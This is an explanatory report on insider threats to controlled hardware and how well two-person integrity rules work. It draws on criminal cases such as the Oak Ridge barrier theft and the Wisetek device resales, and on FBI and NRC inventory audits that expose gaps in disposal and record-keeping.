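# Insider threats to controlled hardware and the effectiveness of two-person integrity rules

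## What are controlled hardware, insiders and two-person rules?

Controlled hardware is equipment restricted by law, treaty or security rules. Someone other than the holder decides who may have it, where it may go and how it must be disposed of. An insider is someone with authorised access to the equipment, the site that holds it or its records. Most fences, locks and guards are there to stop strangers, and insiders pass them every working day. The usual safeguard against insiders is a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in an action or access so that nobody handles the equipment alone.

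### The hardware and the duties that come with it

The public rules for cryptographic equipment are unusually detailed. Armed forces and foreign ministries use this equipment to scramble their messages. A key is the secret setting that lets one machine read what another has scrambled. The US government calls the protection of the machines, messages and keys communications security, or COMSEC.

Enrichment components are the working parts of centrifuges that enrich uranium. Governments control them because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, with more processing, bomb material. Weapons parts range from the internal components of a warhead to small items that are easy to sell. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, mentions soldiers and civilian Defense Department employees who conspired to steal and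 sell Army equipment, including the sight for a grenade launcher. Advanced AI chips, which train and run large AI models, are a recent addition to controlled hardware, and US export rules keep them from some buyers. The harm from a loss depends on the item. A stolen encryption key can expose every message sent under it, while a stolen centrifuge rotor or AI chip is useful to whoever has it.

A compliance regime is the set of rules, records, inspections and penalties that keeps controlled hardware where it should be. It may impose up to three duties on the holder: keep the item in place, account for it, and destroy it when its use ends. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), the manual for cryptographic accounts in the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard, covers all three. Secret and Top Secret keys may travel only with the defence courier service,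 State Department couriers or individually cleared staff. They must be inside two opaque wrappers, and the outer one must not reveal the contents. For some equipment on military flights, the Navy calls for a signed tally at each handover. This creates a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an item, when and where. Accounting also requires reconciliation, which means comparing independent records with each other and with the physical items. The final record is the certificate of destruction, a signed statement that the listed items no longer exist.

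The duty to destroy is harder to audit than the other duties. An auditor who doubts an inventory can count what is in the storeroom, but once a machine has been shredded there may be nothing left to check, and the record depends largely on the word of the people who were present.

Protection also weakens as equipment nears disposal. Under the Navy's rules, a machine that works with removable keys, PINs or passwords counts as unclassified once staff remove them and ship them separately. An unclassified cryptographic machine with no key loaded needs only one wrapper and may go by registered mail. A device sent for disposal will normally be in this state, since the Navy generally wants keys removed before any shipment. This makes sense for protecting messages, but it does less to protect the machine itself, which somebody may still want.

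### Insiders

*Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats*, an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide for states and the operators of nuclear sites, identifies access, authority and knowledge as the advantages an insider has over an outsider. Access includes permission to enter the site and remote access to computers that control processes or hold sensitive information. Authority covers an insider's own tasks and sometimes the power to direct other employees. Knowledge ranges from a rough idea of the site to an expert understanding of how its protection works.

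People hold these in different combinations. A cleaner may have access and little else. A records clerk can have authority over the ledger without touching an item. In San Francisco in 2008, one network administrator held all three. He locked the city out of its own networks for weeks, including payroll and police records, and nobody else had the passwords. This combination makes insiders hard to stop. The IAEA noted in the 2008 edition of its guide that they can get around safety measures, material accounting and operating procedures as well as physical barriers, and that they have more chances to pick the weakest target.

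Insiders also differ in why they act and with whom, which matters a great deal for any rule that relies on a colleague. The simplest case is the lone thief. In January 2009 a researcher left Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory with 22 vials of Ebola material. According to Pedersen, laboratory officials did not know the vials were missing until US customs officers found them in the boot of the researcher's car close to four months later. The researcher cited a new job and a wish not to start the work again from nothing.

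Collusion is cooperation between two or more insiders to defeat a control, as in the Army equipment ring. A two-person rule is least effective against collusion because the person who should object is taking part.

A coerced employee does not want to steal anything. In December 2004, armed gangs took hostages from the families of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast, who both held keys to the vault. The two men worked a normal day, waited for their colleagues to leave and then let the robbers in, who took £26.5 million. (One of the men was later tried for conspiracy and acquitted.) Two authorised people were present throughout, so a head count would not have revealed a problem. The 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow involved both willing and coerced insiders. An employee who was in on the plan gave the robbers a door key, details of the alarm and the names of the two guards who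 each knew part of the vault combination. The robbers then doused the guards with flammable liquid until they gave in.

Insiders can also do harm through carelessness. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats*, an essay on nuclear command systems, quotes a definition under which an insider may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which stores dangerous pathogens, has had to disclose the loss of a box containing a deadly virus strain, which could have happened without a thief. Carelessness also makes it easier for other types of insider to do harm, since a thief who works alone often depends on a colleague who has stopped paying attention.

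### Two-person integrity

Two-person integrity (TPI) is the strict form of the two-person rule that the US government applies to cryptographic keys. The Walker spy ring sold such keys to the Soviet Union from inside the US Navy. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the government's classified networks, defines TPI in its 2015 glossary as a system of storage and handling that prevents anyone from accessing certain keying material alone. At least two authorised people must be present, each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand. A guard who stands beside a technician without knowing what the technician should be doing does not meet this condition.

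A US Navy training text, *Two-Person Integrity*, turns the idea into physical requirements:

- Two authorised people stay present for as long as anyone is handling the material.
- The safe or other container has two combination locks.
- Equipment has two locking devices and a physical barrier.

No one person, including the custodian responsible for the account, may ever have sole possession of the material or hold all the combinations or keys needed to open the safe alone.

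The two locks protect the material when the room is empty, because neither keyholder can come back alone at night and open the safe. Once the safe is open, the only protection left is the second person watching. If a unit kept both locks but let one person finish the job while the other went to lunch, the material would be unprotected during that time.

The Navy's manual also applies the rule to producing and transporting keys. The machine that produces electronic keys requires two people with the right privileges to output a Top Secret one. Staff who carry Top Secret keys between units must observe TPI in transit. The defence and State Department courier services are exempt while they have the package, but the rule applies again when a Top Secret account collects it.

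Sources differ on what TPI covers. The committee limits it to keying material, while the training text also includes cryptographic maintenance manuals and equipment containing COMSEC material. An unkeyed machine in a storeroom awaiting destruction falls outside the committee's definition, though local rules may still require TPI for it.

### Rules that resemble it

Several other controls also require two people instead of one, and officials often use their names loosely, "two-person control" most of all. Pedersen uses it for any arrangement in which no one person can reach an asset alone. The committee's glossary defines it as continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two qualified people, but a note elsewhere in the glossary reserves the term for the cryptographic material of nuclear command and control.

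The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *no-lone zone (NLZ)* as an area that, when staffed, must contain at least two cleared people within sight of each other. Two-person access control requires both people to identify themselves before either can enter a place such as a data centre. Separation of duties, which is common in banking, applies to a process. The US bank regulator's manual, which Pedersen quotes, describes it as a transaction that needs two or more individuals to complete, so that one person checks another's work. NIST's *dual authorization* is the closest to TPI. Its definition uses nearly the same words, but it covers other resources as well as cryptographic keys and requires both people to act as well as be present.

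| Control | What it attaches to | What the two people do | What one person can still do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person integrity | Cryptographic keys | Stay with the material while it is out, and hold separate combinations when it is locked away | Nothing with the material, if both follow the rule |
| No-lone zone | A room or area | Remain in sight of each other | Carry out a wrong procedure that the other person sees and does not recognise |
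| Two-person access control | A door | Enter together | Work unobserved once inside |
| Separation of duties | A process | Complete different steps, often at different times | Handle the item during one's own step |

The last row matters most for equipment in storage. Suppose one clerk moves a pallet of retired machines and another signs the ledger. The organisation has separated the duties properly, but the first clerk has still been alone with the pallet. Two-person access control has a similar gap, since a door reader records who came in but not what they did next. An organisation can close that gap by also making the room a no-lone zone.

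Split knowledge, the reason for the two combinations, means dividing a secret so that no individual or team ever knows the whole of it. The crude method is to cut a code in half, which leaks information. Someone who knows three digits of a six-digit code has only 1,000 possibilities left to try, instead of 1,000,000. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir found a way to divide a secret into any number of shares so that a chosen minimum recovers it and fewer shares reveal nothing about it.

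When two holders are needed to recover the secret, Shamir's method uses a straight line. The secret is the point where a randomly chosen line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line, which reveals the secret. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line can be drawn from it to every possible secret. This is exactly true in the modular arithmetic Shamir used. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, protects a recovery key for the domain name system with shares of this kind and needs at least five shareholders to rebuild it. These safeguards control how the safe is opened, but not what people do afterwards.

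### From bank safes to nuclear weapons

The documented history of two-person control that Pedersen assembled begins with a gold shipment in 1855, long before the missile officers turning their keys together that films have made familiar. The South-Eastern Railway Company was carrying gold worth £12,000, roughly £1.2 million in 2016 prices, from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, each with its own key. When officials weighed the boxes at Boulogne, one was about forty pounds lighter than it had been in London and the other two were slightly heavier. This revealed the theft, but the thief was identified only sixteen months later, when a career criminal, Edward Ager, confessed in order to take revenge on an accomplice. Ager had copied both keys, one with the help of a railway insider and the other from a cupboard that an employee had left unlocked.

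Pedersen treats the Great Gold Robbery as an early defeat of two-person control, though the railway may not have had such control. In Pedersen's summary, one key stayed in London and the other in Folkestone, so that nobody could open the safes on the train. But according to the oldest account Pedersen found, from 1859, the company issued both keys to each of three people: an agent in London, an agent in Folkestone and the captain of the ship. If that is right, the safes had two locks but no two-person rule, since any of the three could have opened them alone. In both versions, the locks worked and the failure was in how people looked after the keys.

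Bankers worried about lawsuits later put the advice in writing. In September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association reported in New York on the liability of firms that rented out safe deposit boxes. It complained that attendants took out and replaced boxes while "handling both keys", sometimes with the customer out of sight, which it blamed on excessive courtesy on one side and laziness on the other. The committee recommended that a firm never keep a key to a rented box and never leave an open vault without an attendant. It also recommended that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed the vault, and that someone other than the person who wound the time lock confirm the hour it was set for. By 1914 an Illinois company could tell the courts, as a matter of routine, that its boxes opened only when the customer and the company acted together.

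Pedersen's record of nuclear weapons begins in 1962, with a memorandum from President Kennedy on locking devices for weapons assigned to NATO. The science adviser Jerome Wiesner listed what the locks should guard against, starting with "an individual psychotic". His list also included unauthorised use by American or allied forces and seizure by an organised group. A Brookings Institution study that Pedersen cites dates the idea to 1958, with dual combination locks in the early versions. How the practice got from bank vaults to warheads is unknown. Pedersen's theory is that other industries copied the banks, but no document between 1914 and 1962 supports it, and the military could as easily have thought of the practice independently.

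A 1979 naval report called for a two-man rule for access to nuclear material. Later Air Force instructions also require each person in a no-lone zone to be able to detect a wrong or unlawful act. Pedersen considers this requirement a major development, though the military may only have written down an existing practice. A US Army training text, *Two-Person Rule*, has the same requirement for nuclear and chemical weapons. The current definition in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* is broader, and aims to ensure that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive "or other crucial asset".

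### Pedersen's three questions

Pedersen draws three questions from this history for anyone who designs such a control. What is the threat to the asset? How should the control be built around it? How does the organisation know that the people who operate the control are protecting their own access from misuse?

The threat depends on who wants the item and how badly, which may not be clear from its price. A petty thief and a foreign state may want the same object but will use very different resources to get it. Insiders are the only threat that appears in all eight industries Pedersen reviewed, from casinos to biological laboratories. Pedersen divides security measures into engineered ones, such as a safe that needs two keys, and human ones, such as a rule that two employees count the cash together. Human measures are cheaper to introduce but last only as long as people keep following them,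 while engineered measures keep working when people are tired or in a hurry.

Organisations have mostly answered the third question by vetting. They look for honest employees without debts, addictions or criminal friends, much as the Victorian safe deposit companies did. There is less evidence that this works than its popularity suggests. In 2010 a TransUnion representative told Oregon legislators that the credit agency had no research showing a statistical link between a person's credit report and the likelihood of fraud. Vetting for honesty also does little about coercion, because a gang can still threaten an honest employee who has a family. Someone also has to vet the vetters, and Pedersen raises this regress without resolving it.

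Pedersen found no sign that any of the eight industries had formally asked whether two-person control was adequate to the threats it faced.

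## How have people diverted equipment they were supposed to destroy?

If a thief takes a laptop from a pallet of retired machines, nobody raises an alarm. The laptop no longer has a user, and its owner has written it off, has paid somebody to take it away and expects never to see it again. If a laptop in daily use disappeared, its user would notice within hours.

The owner usually gets a certificate of destruction, but it is evidence that a machine was destroyed only if certificates are harder to get for machines that still exist. Suppose an agency believes that two in every hundred of its retired machines are diverted. If a dishonest contractor certifies stolen machines as readily as shredded ones, a certificate should not change that estimate.

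The wait before destruction has other weaknesses. Equipment from many users collects in a few storerooms and vans, where a small number of people, often contractors, handle it. They tend to think of it as rubbish because everyone around them treats it that way. Its book value can also fall to nothing while outsiders will still pay for it. Two criminal cases, one at a uranium plant in Tennessee and one at a disposal firm in Maryland, show how these weaknesses can lead to diversion.

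### Roy Oakley and the K-25 barrier

The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was built during the Second World War to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion. Pumps pushed uranium in gas form against a porous barrier. Molecules that carry the lighter isotope, uranium-235, move very slightly faster than the others, so slightly more of them get through. One pass barely changes the mixture, so a plant needs a very long series of them.

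The barrier is the hard part to make. In Arms Control Wonk's *A. Q. Oakley Bust* (2007), nuclear proliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis quotes a textbook's description of the barriers used in American plants. They were sheets of sintered nickel, a metal powder fused into a solid, that were a few microns thick and had to withstand pressure for years. The manufacturing methods are still secret.

The enrichment plant closed for good in 1987. By 2005, Roy Lynn Oakley was working at the site, where Bechtel Jacobs was managing the cleanup for the Department of Energy. According to CBS News' *FBI Sting Nabs Janitor Selling Nuke Parts*, Oakley was a labourer who also escorted other contract workers dismantling the plant. He had a security clearance. He had been told he could not disclose the secrets he had access to, according to the Justice Department's summary of his plea agreement in Space War's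 *Former Employee Pleads Guilty To Leaking Nuclear Secrets* (2009).

Part of Oakley's job was to break up barrier for disposal. Under the plea deal, as CBS News reported it, he admitted sneaking out six pieces of hardware in 2006 that he should have broken apart. Three of them were barrier tubes four inches long. (The trade journalist Tim Wilson counted four tubes: Wilson (2009), in *Former Energy Worker Admits Trying To Sell Nuclear Secrets*, also reported that Oakley thought the American process was better than the French one.)

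That belief may explain why Oakley tried to sell the parts to France. He telephoned the French consulates in Atlanta and Chicago and the embassy in Washington. World Nuclear News' *Proliferating janitor pleads guilty* pointed out that France had mastered enrichment more than forty years earlier and had no use for the parts. "They laughed at him," according to a document that Oakley's lawyer filed. French officials also reported the offer to the FBI.

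An FBI agent then posed as a representative of a foreign government. After a series of recorded calls, the agent met Oakley on 26 January 2007. Oakley, who had brought a handgun, handed over the parts and took $200,000 in cash, and the FBI arrested him on the spot.

A grand jury charged Oakley that July with disclosing Restricted Data, the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and enrichment, and with converting to his own use government property worth more than $1,000 (Department of Justice, *Former Oak Ridge Bechtel Jacobs Employee Charged with Violating Atomic Energy Act*, 2007). He pleaded guilty to the disclosure charge in January 2009, on the day his trial was due to start, and went to prison for six years.

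Oakley's original lawyer, Herb Moncier, had called the pieces "trash" and said his client's job was to break up metal rods so they could be thrown away. That argument did not save Oakley, but the parts must have looked like trash to the people who handled them. The plant had been shut for two decades and was being demolished. The textbook that Lewis quoted assumes that barrier tubes are about two metres long, because there are no published figures. If that is roughly right, a four-inch piece was already only a fragment of a tube, though the government still considered it secret.

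### What exposed Oakley

Oakley was caught because he tried to sell the parts. The French tip came before the sting, and prosecutors did not describe any inventory shortfall. According to the indictment, he stole the parts around 17 October 2006, about fourteen weeks before the FBI arrested him. If he had kept them at home, the site would probably still be counting them as scrap.

Gerald Boyd, who managed the Energy Department's Oak Ridge office, said in 2007 that the investigation "demonstrates the strength of our system". In July 2010, however, the department cited its contractor, Bechtel Jacobs, for three violations and proposed a penalty of $562,500, according to the department's statement in ElectricNet's *Department Of Energy Cites Bechtel Jacobs For Classified Information Security* (2010). The company had no effective, integrated security system and had not put classification markings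 where the rules required them. In its self-assessments, it had also failed to find any of the broad security failings that the theft exposed.

The last of these is the most damaging. Bechtel Jacobs had been inspecting itself, and the inspections had found none of these problems. The department learned of them because a thief chose an unwilling buyer. (The department's own record of the episode is not perfect either. The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation, Bechtel Jacobs* (2010) puts the theft in October 2009, nine months after Oakley pleaded guilty.)

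Two-person integrity requires a second person who can recognise a wrong procedure, and the missing markings could make that harder. A co-worker who saw Oakley pocket an unmarked length of tube might have taken it for a souvenir. The official statements don't mention anyone watching Oakley, who was himself an escort, a job that normally involves watching other people.

A later incident at the same site shows how storage can make inspection harder. UCOR (2014), a contractor that worked on the cleanup after Bechtel Jacobs, reported inadequate foam in some of its converters, the large vessels that hold the barrier. The foam was supposed to hide the converters' classified insides. Staff found four converters with this problem, then nineteen more in a stock of 180 to 200. Fourteen of the nineteen could have revealed their contents.

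Each converter weighed about 12,000 pounds, and the company had parked them so that nobody could reach them or see in. This also prevented staff on inspection rounds from examining them and seeing that the seals had failed. Heavy equipment had shaken some of the foam loose while moving the converters, with uncleared workers in the area. Nobody alleged a theft, and a vessel that heavy is hard to steal.

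### Nikhil Parekh and the certificates

Organisations often pay an IT asset disposition (ITAD) company to collect their old computers, erase the data and shred or recycle the machines. Nikhil Parekh drove for one such company from February 2019 to September 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Guilty Plea in Theft and Sale of Hundreds of Government-Issued Phones*. Prosecutors did not name the company, but Staub (2025), in *ITAD employee admits to stealing and reselling devices*, identified it from the court papers as Wisetek, an Irish firm with a warehouse in Hyattsville, Maryland.

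Wisetek's drivers collected retired equipment from government agencies and private companies. They were supposed to shred it on the client's premises or take it to one of the firm's secure shredding sites. From 2022 to 2023, Parekh and others sold some of it to electronics shops instead. The clients still received certificates stating that Wisetek had wiped and destroyed their devices.

The jobs were large. Parekh's signed plea covers thefts from three identified loads, as Staub reported:

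- In January 2023, ten pallets of government phones, computers and other equipment from a federal contractor.
- In March 2023, more than 400 laptops, 1,300 smartphones and 70 servers, along with cameras and video phones, from a government warehouse in Landover, Maryland.
- In June 2023, hundreds more devices from the same warehouse.

These figures are the sizes of the loads, but the number of devices stolen from each is less certain. The plea also covers thefts, in unstated quantities, from other agencies and private businesses.

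Parekh often worked with a partner. They loaded the van, scanned the devices into Wisetek's tracking system and did any on-site shredding the client wanted. Both were in on the thefts, so the second person gave the client no protection. The pair also sold devices that other Wisetek employees had collected elsewhere, so a client's devices could be stolen even if an honest crew had picked them up.

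In July 2023 Parekh offered a batch of devices to a used-electronics shop in Haymarket, Virginia. The owner noticed that many had stickers marking them as the property of US government agencies. At least one was still connected to government cloud software. Parekh said that everything was due for destruction and that the government devices should be used for parts. The owner was uneasy and asked whether the government would "come looking for me or something", but paid $1,000 for the first batch.

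Officers arrived two weeks later and found 258 devices that Wisetek should have destroyed. Investigators traced 18 to the January job, 72 to the Landover warehouse, and the remaining 168 to other agencies and companies. The asset tags helped by linking second-hand phones and laptops to particular owners. Agents from the US Capitol Police and the US Agency for International Development used the tags to follow other sales through resellers in the region and beyond. The device that was still connected to a government system may have led the officers to the shop, but prosecutors did not confirm this.

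The owners of the devices then confirmed that they had given them to Wisetek to destroy. The published accounts contain no sign that any owner had reported a loss before investigators contacted them. They had no reason to, since each had a certificate of destruction. At least some of the contracts required Wisetek to certify destruction before the client paid, so the firm had a commercial reason to issue certificates promptly.

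Parekh pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy, for selling stolen goods. The maximum sentence was five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. In May 2025, a judge gave him one year of probation and ordered him to pay about $10,000 in fines and restitution (Staub, 2025, *Former Wisetek driver sentenced for ITAD theft*).

By then prosecutors had learned that after Wisetek fired Parekh, he went to a similar company and did much the same thing. When agents searched his home in June 2024, they found devices that the new employer's clients had sent for wiping and recycling. Iron Mountain, which bought Wisetek in September 2024, called the affair an "isolated historical incident". That description is hard to reconcile with his conduct at the second company, or with the prosecutors' view that there were probably greater losses and more victims than they could prove.

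The data on the devices may have been worth more than the devices themselves. In text messages with a reseller, Parekh indicated that only a small percentage of a given load was completely clean of data. Some of the information that clients had paid to have destroyed went on sale.

### Would checking the lists have caught it?

Kyle Marks, who runs a consulting firm in the disposal trade, told Staub that the remedy is for clients themselves to promptly compare their list of what they shipped with the list of what the disposal firm received. He cited the bank Morgan Stanley, which lost track of equipment it believed was with the disposal firm Arrow Electronics. In his view, the bank did not compare the records until it was too late.

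This is good advice, but it would have caught only some of what Parekh did. Comparing the lists would expose a device that never reached the second one. But the drivers scanned devices into Wisetek's system when they collected them, so devices that went missing after the scan would appear on both lists. To catch those, somebody independent of the drivers would have had to check what arrived at the shredder, a later step than the one Marks described.

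The two cases differ in most other respects, but in both the weak point came between the last time someone else counted the item and its destruction.

| | Roy Oakley | Nikhil Parekh |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Labourer and escort for a cleanup contractor | Driver for a disposal firm |
| Stage of custody | On site, when the parts were due to be broken up | After collection and before shredding |
| Motive | Money: $200,000 for six pieces | Money: many small sales to shops |
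| Missing control | Integrated security, classification markings and self-assessments that worked | An independent check that collected devices reached the shredder |
| Means of discovery | French officials reported the offer to the FBI | Stolen devices turned up in a shop, and asset tags led back to their owners |
| Time to discovery | About three months | About a year |

The Energy Department identified the missing controls in Oakley's case. The entry for Parekh is an inference from how the thefts worked.

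### The price of written-off equipment

Oakley got six years in prison over six pieces of old metal, while Parekh got probation even though prosecutors believed he had taken thousands of devices. The main reason is probably that they broke different laws. Oakley disclosed a secret that was still legally protected after the plant closed. Parekh sold stolen goods, a crime for which the sentence depends more on the money involved, and prosecutors held him accountable for losses of no more than $10,000. His lawyers also pointed to his cooperation and clean record.

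The effect of price is clearer in a third case. Ernesto Saldivar, a contractor at the shipbuilder General Dynamics NASSCO, stole hundreds of military hard drives and laptops from US Navy ships that were in for maintenance and sold them on eBay. The Department of Justice's *Shipyard Contractor Sentenced to Prison* (2024) put their value at almost $600,000, and Saldivar went to prison for 18 months. He took fewer devices than Parekh seems to have, but his came from working ships and had a substantial price. If courts value retired equipment as second-hand goods, the penalty for stealing it will be light however much harm the loss could do. This is a poor deterrent for controlled hardware unless a separate law protects the item itself, as with Oakley's barrier.

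Parekh took equipment at the end of its life, but thieves can also take new equipment that nobody will miss. An IT contractor named King, who worked for the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division between 2021 and 2025, persuaded the department to order thousands of phones it did not need and then stole them. The Department of Justice (2026) put the loss at more than $1.3 million. No employee was waiting for the phones, so none complained when they failed to appear.

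In these four cases, thefts from the disposal queue did not go unnoticed for longer than other thefts. King's fraud, which involved brand-new phones, lasted up to four years. Saldivar took equipment from ships for about nine months, close to Parekh's year and well over Oakley's three months. The argument that theft is hidden when the owner expects the equipment to be gone rests on what the owner can observe, and four cases are far too few to test it by comparing durations.

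### The cases nobody knows about

All these thefts were discovered, which makes them a poor sample of thefts in general. Oakley offered his parts to a government that did not want them and promptly told the FBI. Parekh sold devices that still carried government stickers. If Oakley had found a willing buyer, or Parekh's devices had been less conspicuous, the thefts might never have been discovered. Known cases therefore probably make insiders look clumsier, and discovery quicker, than they really are.

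In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams looked for patterns in seven insider cases at nuclear and radiological sites, drawn from what they called the most thorough collection available. Money was a motive in five of them. Leonid Smirnov, who took highly enriched uranium from a Russian institute, wanted a new stove and refrigerator. He had authorised access to the material and took small amounts while colleagues were out of the room. Most of the others also relied on access that came with their jobs.

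None of the seven sites had a strong habit of reporting suspicions. In two cases, people at the site knew what was going on but kept quiet, either because someone had coerced them or because they had found a way to excuse it. At one Russian plant, workers explained that their colleagues had no other way to make money. The thieves there included a production director, the deputy head of finance, engineers and technicians, so a two-person rule could easily have paired two thieves.

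Two of the seven insiders were temporary contract workers, and Oakley, Parekh, Saldivar and King all worked for contractors too. Organisations often hire outside firms to demolish plants, refit ships and collect old computers, so contractors are the people most likely to have access to the equipment. We can't tell from these case studies whether contractors are less trustworthy than permanent staff, because the studies don't include how many people in each group handled such equipment without stealing it.

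Investigators can identify a thief and still be unable to trace most of the stolen equipment. In the summer of 2023, they intercepted about 500 devices from resellers around Washington, which prosecutors called "a mere snapshot". When investigators interviewed Parekh the following year, he had trouble remembering how many thousands he had taken. If that means at least two thousand, they had recovered a quarter of them at most. They had receipts for earlier loads, but the shops had long since resold those devices, and investigators could no longer trace them.

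## How do inventories, logs and audits miss a diversion?

No published account credits an inventory with catching Oakley or Parekh, although catching thefts is much of the point of having one.

An inventory checks the items in a room against a list. It can expose a theft only if the stolen item was on the list, the thief could not change the list, and the person counting can tell the item from a substitute. Records often fall short of this even when no one means to deceive. Clerks run out of labels, contractors skip a scan, or a camera breaks, and a thief can then use the gap.

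### How items drop out of the record

An inventory check cannot reveal the loss of an item that nobody recorded. In early 2024, inspectors found 384 new laptops without property tags in a warehouse of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants. The agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (OIG), explained in its *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Information Technology Asset Management* (2024) that about a month's deliveries had needed more than 1,700 tags, and the office that issued them had run out.

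The laptops had no tags, so they stayed out of the database for three months. If somebody had taken ten of them in that time, the database would not have shown the loss. The delivery papers might have revealed it, but only if someone had thought to compare them with the laptops on the pallets.

An item can also disappear from the records when someone removes it from a larger machine, because organisations tend to label a computer but not the parts inside it.

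In other cases a record exists, but the person who holds the item also keeps the record. A storekeeper who controls both the stock and the ledger can make the two agree even if items are missing. Most storekeepers are honest, but an auditor can't identify a dishonest one by checking the ledger against the stock.

The last gap occurs when someone records an item as destroyed while it still exists. Later counts will omit the item, and its owner, like Parekh's clients, will have no reason to look for it.

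### Loose drives at the FBI

The FBI sends much of its retired electronics to one building in the Washington area, where contractors wipe and shred it. The FBI estimated that they would process about 5,000 computers and 15,000 disk drives a year. In October 2023, auditors from the Justice Department's inspector general visited the building while reviewing the contract. They were worried enough by what they saw to send the FBI a separate warning before finishing the audit (DOJ OIG, *Notification of Concerns Identified in the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Inventory Management*, 2024).

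The FBI tracked each computer by a property label on the outside of its case. Some field offices removed the drives and shipped them loose, so the system still tracked the empty case but no longer tracked the drive that held the data. FBI policy did not require staff to account for internal drives, which it classed as expendable items with a normal life of less than two years.

Field offices did not always state how many drives they were sending, so the receiving team could not check that everything had arrived. Some computers arrived without a drive, and the receiving staff told the auditors that they would not ask why. To save on shipping costs, staff had to take the drives out of Top Secret computers and send them by defence courier. Those drives had no individual record either.

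The loose drives went into pallet-sized boxes marked "NON-ACCOUNTABLE". One box stood open in a work area, and a staff member said such boxes could stay unsecured for days or weeks until they were full. In the storage aisles, the auditors found another box, dated January 2022, that had been waiting for 21 months. Its wrapping was torn and it held drives marked Secret. The destruction team left loose drives until last, after Top Secret equipment, items worth more than $100,000 and ordinary tracked equipment such as laptops, so the items with no record were also exposed to theft the longest.

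The FBI's access list for the building had 395 names, including 63 contractors from at least 17 companies. No barrier separated the pallets of drives from the mail, logistics and IT staff who shared the space. The auditors did not report any theft, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because the supervisor and a contractor both confirmed that they would not know if someone took drives from a pallet.

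The FBI accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations, on tracking, marking and physical security. It installed a locked cage for drives waiting for a full pallet. It also said field offices would have to enter each extracted drive's serial number in the tracking system before shipping it. This would close the gap at the right point, because each drive would get its own record when it was removed from the computer.

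Progress has been slow. By 28 February 2026, only the recommendation on physical security had closed, and DOJ OIG still listed those on tracking and marking as open. The FBI planned to complete both by the end of fiscal 2026 in September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding Government Accountability Office & Inspector General Recommendations* (2026).

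Destruction of the drives was more reliable than their storage. The completed review, DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Media Destruction Services Contract* (2025), found that the contractor met the required standards when it wiped and destroyed the drives it processed. However, the contractor had no written procedures, and the most recently trained technician trained each new one. Proper destruction also does not protect drives that go missing beforehand.

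### Monitoring that nobody watches

Cameras and access logs are supposed to compensate for weak inventories. At the FBI's building, a camera by the door to the destruction area did not work, and other important areas had no camera. The FBI said in December 2023 that it was installing a new system, but it had not finished by February 2024, and in June it was still seeking a waiver to allow the installation. Staff also did not lower the destruction area's metal roll-up door at the end of the day, and neither the supervisor nor the contractor explained why.

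The building's approval to store Secret drives on open shelves had also lapsed. An interim approval expired in March 2016, and the FBI granted the final one in January 2024, after the auditors had asked to see it. Apparently, nobody responsible for checking had noticed the lapse for nearly eight years. The FBI called it an administrative oversight.

Some monitoring collects useful data but has no effect because nobody looks at the results. The FBI's contractor submitted monthly reports, and the FBI's tracking system also held data on the work. The 2025 audit found that the FBI had not analysed trends in either, and had set no limit on the size of the backlog. The auditors were concerned with productivity, but the same data could have shown which pallets had been on the shelves for almost two years.

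An insider may also turn monitoring off deliberately. This is mainly a problem of design rather than bad character. If the person who holds an item can also stop the camera or edit the log, the control depends on the honesty of the person it is meant to check. A better design sends the alarm about a dead camera to someone outside the room, who can act on it without the holder's permission. That person should treat the gap in the footage as a reason to count the stock, as well as to call a repair technician.

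### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database

The untagged laptops were one of four problems that a caller reported to the NRC's hotline in December 2023. The inspectors confirmed all four, including errors in the agency's equipment database. They looked for all 980 laptops, desktops and tablets that the database listed in eight storage locations, and did not find 666 of them (68%) in their listed locations. They also found 149 items in rooms whose lists did not include them.

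The figure of 666 measures how wrong the database was, not how many computers the agency had lost. The inspectors did not check whether the items were in other rooms or on somebody's desk.

In a smaller check in the same evaluation, inspectors found that 12 of the 133 employees who left the agency's headquarters in 2023 still had laptops recorded in their names. When the inspectors asked the agency to locate the machines, three of the 12 turned out to have left with four laptops between them. The other nine cases were apparently errors in the records. Most of the 666 could also be record errors, but the inspectors did not establish this.

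Thieves benefit from a database this inaccurate even if they didn't cause the errors. When two out of three items are not where they should be, staff are unlikely to investigate one more missing item.

Two contractors kept the database, and both also handled the equipment. One entered new machines and moved them between the warehouse and headquarters. The other set machines up for users, took them back afterwards and updated their status at each step. The inspectors blamed the errors on weak oversight, because the NRC had not made sure that its contractor carried out the required periodic scans and reconciliation. Agency staff said the data had been unreliable since 2017 and that a move to new software in July 2023 had made it worse.

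More than 1,500 items were waiting at headquarters for disposal, some since 2022. Somebody had apparently added a step to confirm that each machine had been wiped. The step was not in the written procedure, and it left people unsure who was responsible for machines awaiting this check, so the machines piled up. The agency spent about $37,000 on unneeded software licences for them.

NRC OIG's *Status of Recommendations* (2026) reports that the inspector general had closed every recommendation by 4 May 2026, including one for a complete new inventory. The NRC had rewritten its property rules to cover equipment worth less than $2,500, because the old rules were vague about it. The contractor must now wipe each computer within 30 days of the end of a ten-working-day quarantine, and the shorter wait gives a thief less time to steal one. But the contractor also certifies its own work, so the agency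 still needs somebody else to check it.

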